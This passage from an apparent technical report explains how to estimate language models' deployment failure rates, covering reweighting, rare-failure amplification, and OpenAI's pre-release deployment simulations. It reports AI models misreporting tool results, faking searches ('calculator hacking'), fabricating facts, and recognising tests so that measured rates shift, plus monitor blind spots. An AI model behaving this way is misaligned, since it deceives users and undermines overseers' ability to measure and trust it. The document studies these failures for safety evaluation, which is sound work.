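The estimated rate is the sum of π̂_k r_k, and the true rate is the sum of π_k ρ_k. Adding and subtracting π_k r_k splits the difference into two sums:

estimated rate − true rate = sum of (π̂_k − π_k) × r_k + sum of π_k × (r_k − ρ_k).

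Suppose the estimator in the opening example moves 5 percentage points of share from factual to adversarial items, and real coding requests fail 15% of the time instead of 10%.

| Category | Error in share | Effect on estimate | True share | r_k − ρ_k | Effect on estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0 | 0 | 40% | −5 points | −2.0 points |
| Factual | −5 points | −0.2 points | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
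| Adversarial | +5 points | +1.5 points | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | +1.3 points | 100% | | −2.0 points |

The wrong shares raise the estimate from 6.53% to 7.83%, while the true rate is 8.53%. The estimate is only 0.7 points too low because the error in the shares partly cancels the error in the failure rates, so both can be wrong even when the total is close to the truth.

The errors in the shares always add up to zero, so they affect the estimate only when the categories have different failure rates. Moving 5 percentage points of share from factual to coding items would raise the estimate by only 0.3 points. An error of 5 points in a share would be large, but up to a tenth of CytOpT's estimates on blood samples were off by more than that.

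An error in a category's failure rate affects the estimated overall rate in proportion to that category's true share. If real adversarial prompts failed 60% of the time instead of 30%, the true overall rate would rise by 0.15 percentage points. Doubling the failure rate of coding requests would add 4 percentage points. Accuracy therefore matters most in r_k for the common categories, and in the shares of categories whose failure rates are far from the rest.

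The same equation covers the outcome design if r_k is 1 for failures and 0 for everything else. The second sum is then zero, as long as "failure" means the same in both samples. But wrongly assigning 5 percentage points of share to failures now adds the full 5 points to the estimated rate.

### The range that absent categories add

If a share u of the traffic belongs to absent categories, the true rate has an extra term:

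π_1ρ_1 + … + π_Kρ_K + u × ρ_new.

Nobody has measured ρ_new, which could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the possible range of the failure rate widens by u. Suppose u is 5% and the known categories keep their proportions. The known categories then contribute 0.95 × 6.53% = 6.20%, and the total lies between 6.20% and 11.20%. A developer who reports 6.53% without mentioning the absent categories is assuming that the model fails on them at that same average rate.

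The range matters more when failures are rare. If the known categories fail 0.1% of the time and u is 1%, the total could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.1%. The traffic often gives only a lower bound on u, which widens the range further. If u is between 5% and 10% in the opening example, the failure rate could be anywhere from 5.88% to 15.88%.

### Why a category fails at a different rate in deployment

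Reweighting changes how much each category counts, but not the mix of items inside it. Developers often choose evaluation items because they are hard, which makes r_k too high. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models for sycophancy and hallucination with 20 leading questions for each, because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing either. The paper suggests that future work should model ordinary prompts and estimate how often they lead to failures.

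Suppose the 200 coding items in the opening example consist of 100 hard ones, with 18 failures, and 100 routine ones, with 2. Their combined failure rate is still 10%. If only a tenth of real coding requests are hard, the failure rate on real coding requests is 0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.6%. The overall deployment failure rate is then 3.97%, but the estimate stays at 6.53% even if all three category shares are exactly right.

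The wording of a request can affect the chance of failure even more than its difficulty does. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to rewrite 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. The rewrites generally kept the meaning, yet they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most harmful of the 25 rewrites. For Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

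These are the most extreme rewrites of each question, so a typical change is smaller. But a few wordings can dominate a category's average. If one of 25 equally common wordings has a 28% chance of a harmful answer and the others almost none, the average is 1.1%, but an estimate based on only one of the other wordings would be near zero. A general text embedding probably places such rewrites close together, so the transport estimator could hardly detect that users word their questions differently from the test authors.

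The way the model generates its answers also affects r_k. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, 74.0% of the questions led to at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. The second figure counts a question even if only one attempt fails, so it isn't a failure rate, but it shows that many questions with no harmful answer in a single test have a failure probability above zero. A developer should therefore generate the evaluation responses with the same settings as the deployed product, and more than once per prompt.

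The model's environment can also differ, for example in the tools it can call. Williams and colleagues attribute a large part of the error in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking to such differences between the simulated and the real environment.

### Finer categories

One remedy is to divide the categories further. If hard and routine coding requests were separate categories, with their true shares of 4% and 36%, the estimate in the example above would be the correct 3.97%. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) notes that grouping interactions into semantic classes means treating the members of each class as equivalent. That assumption is easier to defend when the classes are narrow.

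The division has to be based on whatever affects failure, and a developer may not know what that is. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated many versions of mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b-low occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A division by topic or difficulty would probably not single out that fraction.

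Finer categories also have fewer labelled items each. With 200 coding items and a failure rate of 10%, r_k has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Coding requests make up 40% of the traffic, so this contributes 0.85 points to the standard error of the total. With only 20 coding items, it would contribute 2.7 points. Chance errors in many small categories largely average out, so the worst case is a category that is common in the traffic but has few evaluation items.

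Saban requires at least three tasks per group to estimate a failure rate. Dividing a budget of 25 tasks equally among 25 groups would give each group only one. Saban therefore guarantees each group a minimum number of tasks and divides the remaining budget in proportion to group size. Even with three tasks, a single group's failure rate remains very uncertain, because three successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

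A developer who can label more items can use the traffic shares to decide how many to label in each category. In the opening example, the total failure rate has a standard error of 1.08 points even with exact shares, and the 500 adversarial items contribute almost nothing to that error. Dividing the same 1,000 items in proportion to the traffic would reduce it to 0.77 points. The errors in the finer categories' shares will grow if those categories are not distinguishable in the embedding.

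### Measuring very small failure rates

For severe failures, such as dangerous instructions, r_k may be one in 100,000 or less. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million responses. Several methods from 2026 need far fewer because they make failures more common during the test and then correct for the increase.

Angell and colleagues change the model. They add a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and give each harmful answer the weight

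probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version.

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the tested model to write a particular answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

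*Amplify, Locate, Estimate*, or ALE, is designed for failures that safety training has made rare. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, illustrate it with a model trained to compare two secret codes in constant time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison instead, because the running time can then leak information about the secret. In 2,000 attempts there is typically no failure at all. ALE has three steps:

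1. **Amplify.** For every possible next token, compare its log-probability before and after the safety training. Add a multiple of this difference to the log-probability before training, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. A multiple of −1 gives the trained model, 0 the original one, and positive values give models in which the effect of the training is reversed.
2. **Locate.** Generate unlabelled responses at several multiples and measure how far each model has moved from the original. Use this to choose a multiple at which failures should be common, but where the logarithm of the failure rate still rises roughly in a straight line.
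3. **Estimate.** Generate and label about 1,000 responses at that multiple. The fraction that fail gives one point on the line. The slope is the average, over the failing responses, of how fast each one's log-probability rises with the multiple. Follow the line back to the trained model.

In the illustration, the chosen multiple was 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 responses failed, or 12.1%. The trained model is 5.5 units away. If the slope were 1.5, for example, its estimated failure rate would be

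12.1% × exp(−1.5 × 5.5) = 0.003%.

Over such a distance, small errors grow. Changing the slope by 0.1 would change the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with rates they had counted directly, some as low as a few in 100,000. Of these estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the counted rate. The largest misses were eight times too low and five times too high, both for longer pieces of code. On those tasks, importance sampling sometimes did much worse. One of its estimates was about 77 times too low because the amplified model had not produced any of the failing programs seen in the real one. All the tests used short code from one model, Qwen3-8B. ALE also requires the token probabilities from before and after the safety training, which an outside evaluator of a closed model usually can't get.

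Kim and colleagues change the inputs instead. They first draw all versions of a mathematics problem with equal probability. After each of ten rounds, they make the names and numbers that appeared in failures more likely. They then mix in some of the original distribution so that every version can still be drawn, and weight each failure, as in importance sampling, to correct for the changed probabilities. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, their method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. In most other cases it reduced the number of runs more than twofold, but in a few it gave no reduction.

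The method could tell apart models that all solved more than 99.9% of the versions of one problem. The failure rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b-low and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A failure here means the majority of several answers to the same question was wrong, so these aren't failure rates for single responses. The savings depend on failures being concentrated in a few inputs. In three of the problems, one for each model tested, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures.

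None of these methods removes the difference between r_k and ρ_k by itself. ALE and the method of Angell and colleagues measure how often a model fails on given prompts, so the prompts must still represent what users ask. The method of Kim and colleagues requires the probability of each input, which is easy to calculate for a template with equally likely values but not for real requests. A developer could replace the equal probabilities with estimates of how often users choose each value, if the traffic log contains enough examples of the template.

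Estimates for single prompts can also help predict the worst case. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of their 7,725 rewritten questions to predict how likely the rest were to include a question with a high probability of harm. The predictions were reliable, but a random split gives both parts the same mix of questions. If the mix differs in deployment, the developer would first have to reweight the questions by category. If 0.1% of deployment questions exceed a given probability of harm, a set of 1,000 independent questions has a 63% chance of including at least one that does.

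### Estimating the rate without a list of categories

Other methods also use labelled evaluation items and unlabelled traffic, but they don't require dividing inputs into categories so that each request belongs to exactly one. They rely on different assumptions about what stays the same between evaluation and deployment.

**User-defined slices** can overlap. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) lets the developer define each slice with a short function that answers yes or no for each item, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". An item's weight depends on its combination of answers. If long coding requests make up 5% of the evaluation set and 15% of the traffic, each gets a weight of three. Ten functions allow 1,024 combinations, too many to estimate the frequency of each reliably, so Mandoline estimates the weights from the frequencies of single slices and selected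 pairs.

The method assumes covariate shift, that the slices capture every change in the inputs that affects performance, and that the evaluation set contains every relevant kind of input found in the traffic. If the slices omit a relevant property that has changed, the estimate is biased. In tests on text and images, the method's error was up to three times smaller than that of standard weighting methods. In one sentiment-analysis test, Mandoline closely estimated drops in accuracy of up to 23 points.

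In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to learn the weights from the prompts instead of using slices. They reweighted existing code benchmarks to predict the scores of four CodeLlama models on benchmarks they treated as new, with an average absolute error of 1.1% for code correctness. This is direct evidence that reweighting prompts can work for language models, although the targets were other benchmarks rather than deployment data, and the models are several generations old. An error of 1.1% would also be too large for measuring a failure rate of 0.1%. The method assumes that a given prompt is equally hard wherever it appears.

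**Deployment-weighted scores** add cheap labels to this kind of reweighting. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, each evaluation item has a profile, such as its subject or difficulty, and a weight equal to the profile's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the evaluation set. In the opening example, the weights would be 2.0 for coding, 1.98 for factual and 0.01 for adversarial items. People label only a random part of the evaluation set, but a judge scores all of it. The estimate is

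weighted failure rate in the labelled part − c × (weighted judge score in the labelled part − weighted judge score in the whole set).

Suppose the labelled part has a weighted failure rate of 8%, and the judge flags 12% of it but only 10% of the whole set. This suggests that the labelled part contains unusually many failures. With c = 0.8, the estimate falls by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 percentage points, to 6.4%. The judge doesn't need to be accurate, because any constant bias appears in both averages and cancels. The developer estimates c from the data to make the result as precise as possible.

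The proof assumes covariate shift, with weights that are bounded and known exactly. In practice a developer would have to estimate the weights, perhaps with optimal transport, and errors in the shares would carry over to the score. The published experiments test the estimates for individual profiles but not the deployment-weighted version.

**Accuracy prediction from estimated shares** applies when the deployed system is itself a classifier, such as a filter that blocks harmful messages, and a failure is a wrong decision. *LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) assumes label shift, so the filter's error rates for harmful and harmless messages stay the same. It estimates the share of each kind of message and solves linear equations for the number of messages with each combination of true and predicted class. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) points out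 that any measure of accuracy can then be calculated from these counts.

The two-sign example shows how this works if we treat the sign as a filter that flags every text showing 0. In the evaluation set, where half of the texts are failures, the filter is right 75% of the time. If only 10% of the traffic is failures, the filter correctly flags 8% of the traffic and correctly passes 63%, so its accuracy is 71%. The share of flagged texts that are failures falls much further, from 73% to 23%.

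In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) proves that, with two categories, a perfect method for estimating category shares could be used to predict a classifier's accuracy perfectly, and vice versa. To get the accuracy from the shares, one can divide the traffic into flagged and unflagged items and estimate the share of failures in each group. The proof covers only perfect methods, so a good estimate of the shares in the whole sample doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the accuracy. Under label shift, LEAP tended to be more accurate than earlier methods when Volpi and colleagues combined it with a strong method for estimating category shares. Their later paper, *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift* (2026), adds methods that also give the uncertainty of the accuracy estimate.

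**Confidence Optimal Transport** also predicts a classifier's error rate, but it uses transport differently from the estimator of category shares. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) match the classifier's probabilities for the unlabelled items to the labels of the evaluation set. The distance between an item and a label is one minus the probability that the classifier gives that label. The predicted error rate is the lowest average distance over all possible matchings.

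Suppose that a classifier gives each of 100 comments a 90% probability of being harmless. If those probabilities are accurate, its error rate is 10%. But if 30% of the evaluation set was toxic, the method must match 30 of the comments to the label "toxic", counting each as 0.9 of an error, and the other 70 to "harmless", counting each as 0.1. The predicted error rate is therefore 34%. If 30 of the comments are toxic, the true error rate is 30%, and the method has detected that the classifier is overconfident. If only 10 are toxic, the true rate is 10% and the prediction is far too high.

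The method therefore assumes that both samples have the same mix of labels. In one test on photographs of unfamiliar kinds of objects, its predictions were off by 15.9 points on average, compared with 29.6 for predictions based on the classifier's own confidence. A variant that counts the items whose cost exceeds a threshold was off by 5.5. On a set of online comments in which the mix of labels had changed, this variant overestimated the error rate and was off by 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the classifier's confidence.

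For a chatbot, the natural labels are "failure" and "no failure". Assuming that each label is as common in the deployment traffic as in the evaluation set sets the deployment failure rate equal to the raw evaluation score, so the method can't estimate that rate. It could still suit a language model that sorts support requests into fixed types, if the developer has reason to believe that each type is as common in the traffic as in the evaluation set.

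## What forecasts for released language models show

OpenAI has estimated failure rates before a release using a method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, and has checked the estimates against what happened afterwards. The developer runs the new model on a sample of real traffic instead of reweighting an evaluation set to resemble that traffic. The results still matter for reweighting because they show how large the errors can be when the mix of inputs is already nearly right.

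### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for unknown kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit, and add any important ones to the list of categories.
4. Run a judge on the responses. The fraction it flags in each category is the forecast.
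5. After the release, run the same judge on the new model's real responses and compare.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They excluded API traffic, conversations with attached files, and conversations from business customers or from users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The 20 categories were 11 kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as making claims that the model's own reasoning treats as false.

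The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. In April, after the release, they revised the forecasts using an improved simulation, but they did not look at the real rates until the day after filing the revision.

The same judge produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so comparing them can't reveal the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of acceptable responses, that would add 10 flags per 100,000 responses, more than the entire count for GPT-5.4 in five of the 20 categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example of such mistakes, tracing a worse score for hateful content to translation requests, which the company's policies allow.

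### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's hard prompts, which are real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. The other assumed that each category's rate would not change from the previous model.

When a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the comparison was a tie because none of the models failed on any prompt. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. The hard prompts cover only nine categories of harmful content. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of these larger changes.

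The next table shows some of the rates for GPT-5.4, in flags per 100,000 responses. "Lying about tools" means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. "Calculator hacking" means that the model used the web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
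| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Sum of all 20 categories | 1,206 | 1,222 | 1,444 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, given that the rate had tripled. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. Many of the errors cancel when the forecasts are added together, and the total is only 15% below the real figure. Reusing the old rates as forecasts would have given almost the same total.

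OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The median error was a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to reach here because the most common category is over a hundred times as frequent as the rarest, and the categories' order by frequency changes little between models. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for using the previous model's rates as the forecast. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

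The preregistered test gave a similar result. It scored each forecast by how improbable the observed number of flags was under that forecast, then averaged the scores over the categories. The simulation did better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the claim that simulation is more accurate. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have had the better average.

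Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates had changed. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know before the release which categories will change, and the old rate is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in those 11. The simulation seems more useful for warning that a rate is about to change than for measuring the rate.

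The simulation can also reveal a failure type missing from the list of categories, which reweighting can't do. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before that release. The audit found no new failure types in GPT-5.4's real traffic. The researchers assume it catches every new type that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. If so, any type it missed probably has a rate below 3 in 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

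### Errors from the inputs and from the test environment

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. For each category this gives three rates:

- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering messages sent to GPT-5.2
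- M, from GPT-5.4 answering messages sent to GPT-5.4 in the simulation
- R, the real rate.

The error of the forecast is then a product of two factors:

F/R = (F/M) × (M/R).

Only the inputs differ in F/M, and only the environment differs in M/R. The largest errors came mainly from differences in the environment. If the simulation had matched the real product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

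This limits how much better inputs could have improved the forecast for calculator hacking. With F at 1.7 per 100,000 and an input factor of at most about 2.5, M was at most about 4.3. The real rate was 35.2, so even a perfect sample of GPT-5.4's traffic would have given a forecast at least about eight times too low. Reweighting could correct only F/M, since M/R is an error in the categories' failure rates. When the two factors cancel, correcting only the inputs makes the forecast worse.

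The researchers suspect that most of the environment error arose because they generated responses with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a replay of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic matched the real rates of harmful content to within a median factor of 1.2, and chance could explain most of the remaining differences. But the improvements made the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 incomparable with its real rates, so OpenAI couldn't check those forecasts.

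Coding agents are harder to simulate, because an agent may call hundreds of tools that read or change files and online services. OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools' replies. In a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, a judge had to tell the simulated continuation from the real one. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic imitation, and 49.5% of the time, about the level of guessing, when the imitating model could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only versions of online services.

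Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the same approach on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of its predecessor's. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 42.6% of comparisons. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers give the agent different work.

Inputs also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates and found that the typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI changing the models' standing instructions during that time. The researchers sampled messages from a long period and concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. The same probably applies to the traffic sample in optimal-transport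 quantification. An estimate based on months-old traffic may be out of date even if the model is the same.

### Why a curated evaluation set is further from the traffic

The input factor was small partly because the inputs were real ChatGPT conversations, from the same product a few months earlier. We can infer little from this about how much correction an evaluation set needs if its developers chose or wrote the prompts. The table shows how much failure rates can differ by comparing GPT-5.4's rates on OpenAI's hard prompts with its rates in real traffic.

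| Category | Hard prompts | Real traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.0137% | 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.0634% | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.0390% | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.1102% | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.0114% | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0046% | 0 |

The ratios differ too much for a single correction factor to work. Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate factor for each category, using the hard-prompt scores and real rates of the three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, that factor gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation's forecast was 12.0.

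Reweighting would have to recover these very small rates from estimates of the share of traffic that each kind of prompt makes up. If GPT-5.4 also fails on 21.0% of hard harassment prompts in real use, and never produces harassment otherwise, such prompts would make up 0.0634/21.0 = 0.3% of the traffic. Overestimating their share by one percentage point would raise the estimated rate from 0.06% to 0.27%. The evaluation set would also need many ordinary prompts, because hard prompts alone can't match the other 99.7% of the traffic.

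### Public conversations as a stand-in for traffic

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish what they wrote. The new models answered the last message in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

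*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For a predicted rate of 0.1%, that range is 0.009% to 1.1%. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

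An outside evaluator usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference may be due to chance.

Both studies gave every WildChat conversation the same weight, so a company with private traffic could test the transport estimator directly by reweighting WildChat to match that traffic and checking whether the error falls from 2.44 towards 1.75. The model, the judge and the simulation would stay the same, so any improvement would come from the weights. Reweighting could reduce the influence of the greetings, but it couldn't supply the long sessions with tools that WildChat lacks.

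### Models that recognise tests

When a model recognises a test, its measured failure rates can be too low or too high. It might be more careful because it expects a grade, or more careless because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), such awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

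Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from simulated use. The conventional tests included coding tasks, mathematics competitions and scenarios designed to provoke deception. Their format often made them easy to recognize, for example because they contained exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

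This is also a problem for the reweighting. Under label shift, a detector flags the same fraction of each category in both samples. In the group of tests that was hardest to recognise, the detector left 1.1% of transcripts unflagged, compared with 94.6% in real traffic. Different category shares could explain that gap only if at least one category were 94.6/1.1 = 86 times as common in the traffic as in the tests. If the detector flags every test transcript, no change in the shares can explain unflagged traffic. A developer could run this check on an evaluation set before reweighting it.

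Recognising that a transcript comes from a test differs from thinking about being tested while working. Mentions of being tested for alignment appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

Newer models may be harder to test in this way. In the simulation of internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the simulation. Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than its predecessor, and this hardly changed, to 57%, when tasks on which either model showed such awareness were left out. But a model can notice a test without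 mentioning it. Training can also increase awareness. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a rise from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions of a model in the same training run.

### Sorting traffic into categories

The simulation relies on a judge with a written description of each category. This is the classify-and-count method, and it requires running a language model on every response. The transport estimator needs only an embedding of each response, which normally takes much less compute, but someone still has to choose the categories.

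Real traffic can help with that decision. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to look for failures by examining users' reactions. For example, a user's complaint that a source doesn't exist could reveal a type of failure nobody had listed. Failures that users don't notice would be harder to find this way.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI sorted flagged coding sessions into groups, each defined by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. In one group that had grown since the previous model, the user only asked a question and the model started changing things. These groups resemble the split by outcome and kind of request that can make the label shift assumption hold again. But they cover only failures, so a developer would also have to divide the sound responses by situation.

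OpenAI has also announced LASER, a system that combines simple classifiers on embeddings with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating. The transport estimator also uses embeddings, but to estimate a failure rate. A sample chosen by LASER isn't representative of the traffic, so a developer can't use its category shares as estimates of the traffic's shares without correcting for how the system chose it.

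OpenAI also tested how its monitor for coding agents handles a failure category missing from the monitor's instructions. The researchers removed the description of one known category at a time and reran the monitor on real examples. It still gave 95% of the severe cases at least the second-highest severity level seen in practice, but it rated fewer than half of them as severe. At the time, OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated severe, so they might not have read most examples of a new failure type even though the monitor had flagged them.

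## Checking the estimate with labelled deployment samples

If a developer can label a random sample of deployment traffic, the fraction of failures in that sample is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, and category shares aren't needed. This estimate doesn't assume label shift or covariate shift, and it includes failure types missing from the evaluation set, provided the labellers recognise them.

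### How many labels a direct estimate needs

If all n labels are correct and the true failure rate is θ, the standard error is the square root of θ(1 − θ)/n. For a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.31 percentage points with 1,000 labels and 0.25 points with 1,600. Transport needed hundreds of thousands of texts to reach 0.25 points in the two-sign example.

Direct labelling becomes expensive when failures are rare.

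| True failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 labels | Chance of seeing none | Labels for a standard error of a quarter of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | almost 0% | 144 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 16,000 |
| 0.035% | 0.35 | 70% | 46,000 |

The last row is the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4's real traffic, about 35 per 100,000 responses. A sample of 1,000 responses would usually contain no cases, which would rule out only rates above 0.3% at 95% confidence. That limit is more than eight times the true rate.

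Reweighting is still useful when staff can't label deployment responses. Before a release, the new model has no deployment responses, but the input design doesn't need any. Privacy rules may also forbid staff to read conversations but allow an automated system to compute embeddings and report only the shares.

Cost is a weaker reason not to label deployment samples than it used to be, because language models can do most of the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that labels over a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. But even that many labels are too few when a company wants separate rates for many groups of users. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) calculates that labelling a fresh sample every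 day for each version of the product in Pinterest's experiments would take about a billion labels per category per year.

### Dividing the labels among groups

Transport can help a developer decide which items to label. The developer sorts the traffic into groups, for example by each item's largest soft label, and labels a random sample from every group. If w_g is the fraction of the traffic in group g, and y_g the fraction of failures among its n_g labelled items, the estimated failure rate is

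w_1y_1 + w_2y_2 + … + w_Gy_G.

This is stratified sampling. The developer can get the weights w_g by counting items in the traffic log, so the estimate is unbiased even if the soft labels put many items in the wrong group. Using the estimated shares π̂_k as weights instead would carry their errors into the estimate.

Neyman allocation is the most precise way to divide a fixed number of labels among groups. It makes n_g proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). In the opening example, it would assign 502 of 1,000 labels to coding, 488 to factual and 10 to adversarial requests. The standard error would be 0.76 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for labels allocated in proportion to group size and 0.78 for a simple random sample. The gain is tiny because the two large groups have similar failure rates.

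Stratifying helps more when failures are concentrated in a small group. Suppose 1% of the traffic looks suspicious and fails 20% of the time, while the other 99% fails 0.05% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 0.25%. With 1,000 labels, Neyman allocation assigns 153 to the suspicious group and reduces the standard error from 0.16 percentage points to 0.08. However, the 847 labels in the other group would include no failures in about two samples out of three. The developer would then estimate a rate of about 0.2% with too narrow an interval, because it would ignore undetected failures in the large group, which could add as much as 0.35 points at 95% confidence.

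Neyman allocation also requires the failure rates that the developer is trying to find. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates them from a pilot of ten labels per group. If x of m pilot items are correct, it estimates the group's accuracy as (x + ½)/(m + 1), so that no group has an estimated variance of zero. This estimate is too coarse for rare failures. If the large group above had no failures in its ten pilot labels, its estimated failure rate would be 4.5%, about 90 times the true rate, and it would receive nearly all the remaining labels.

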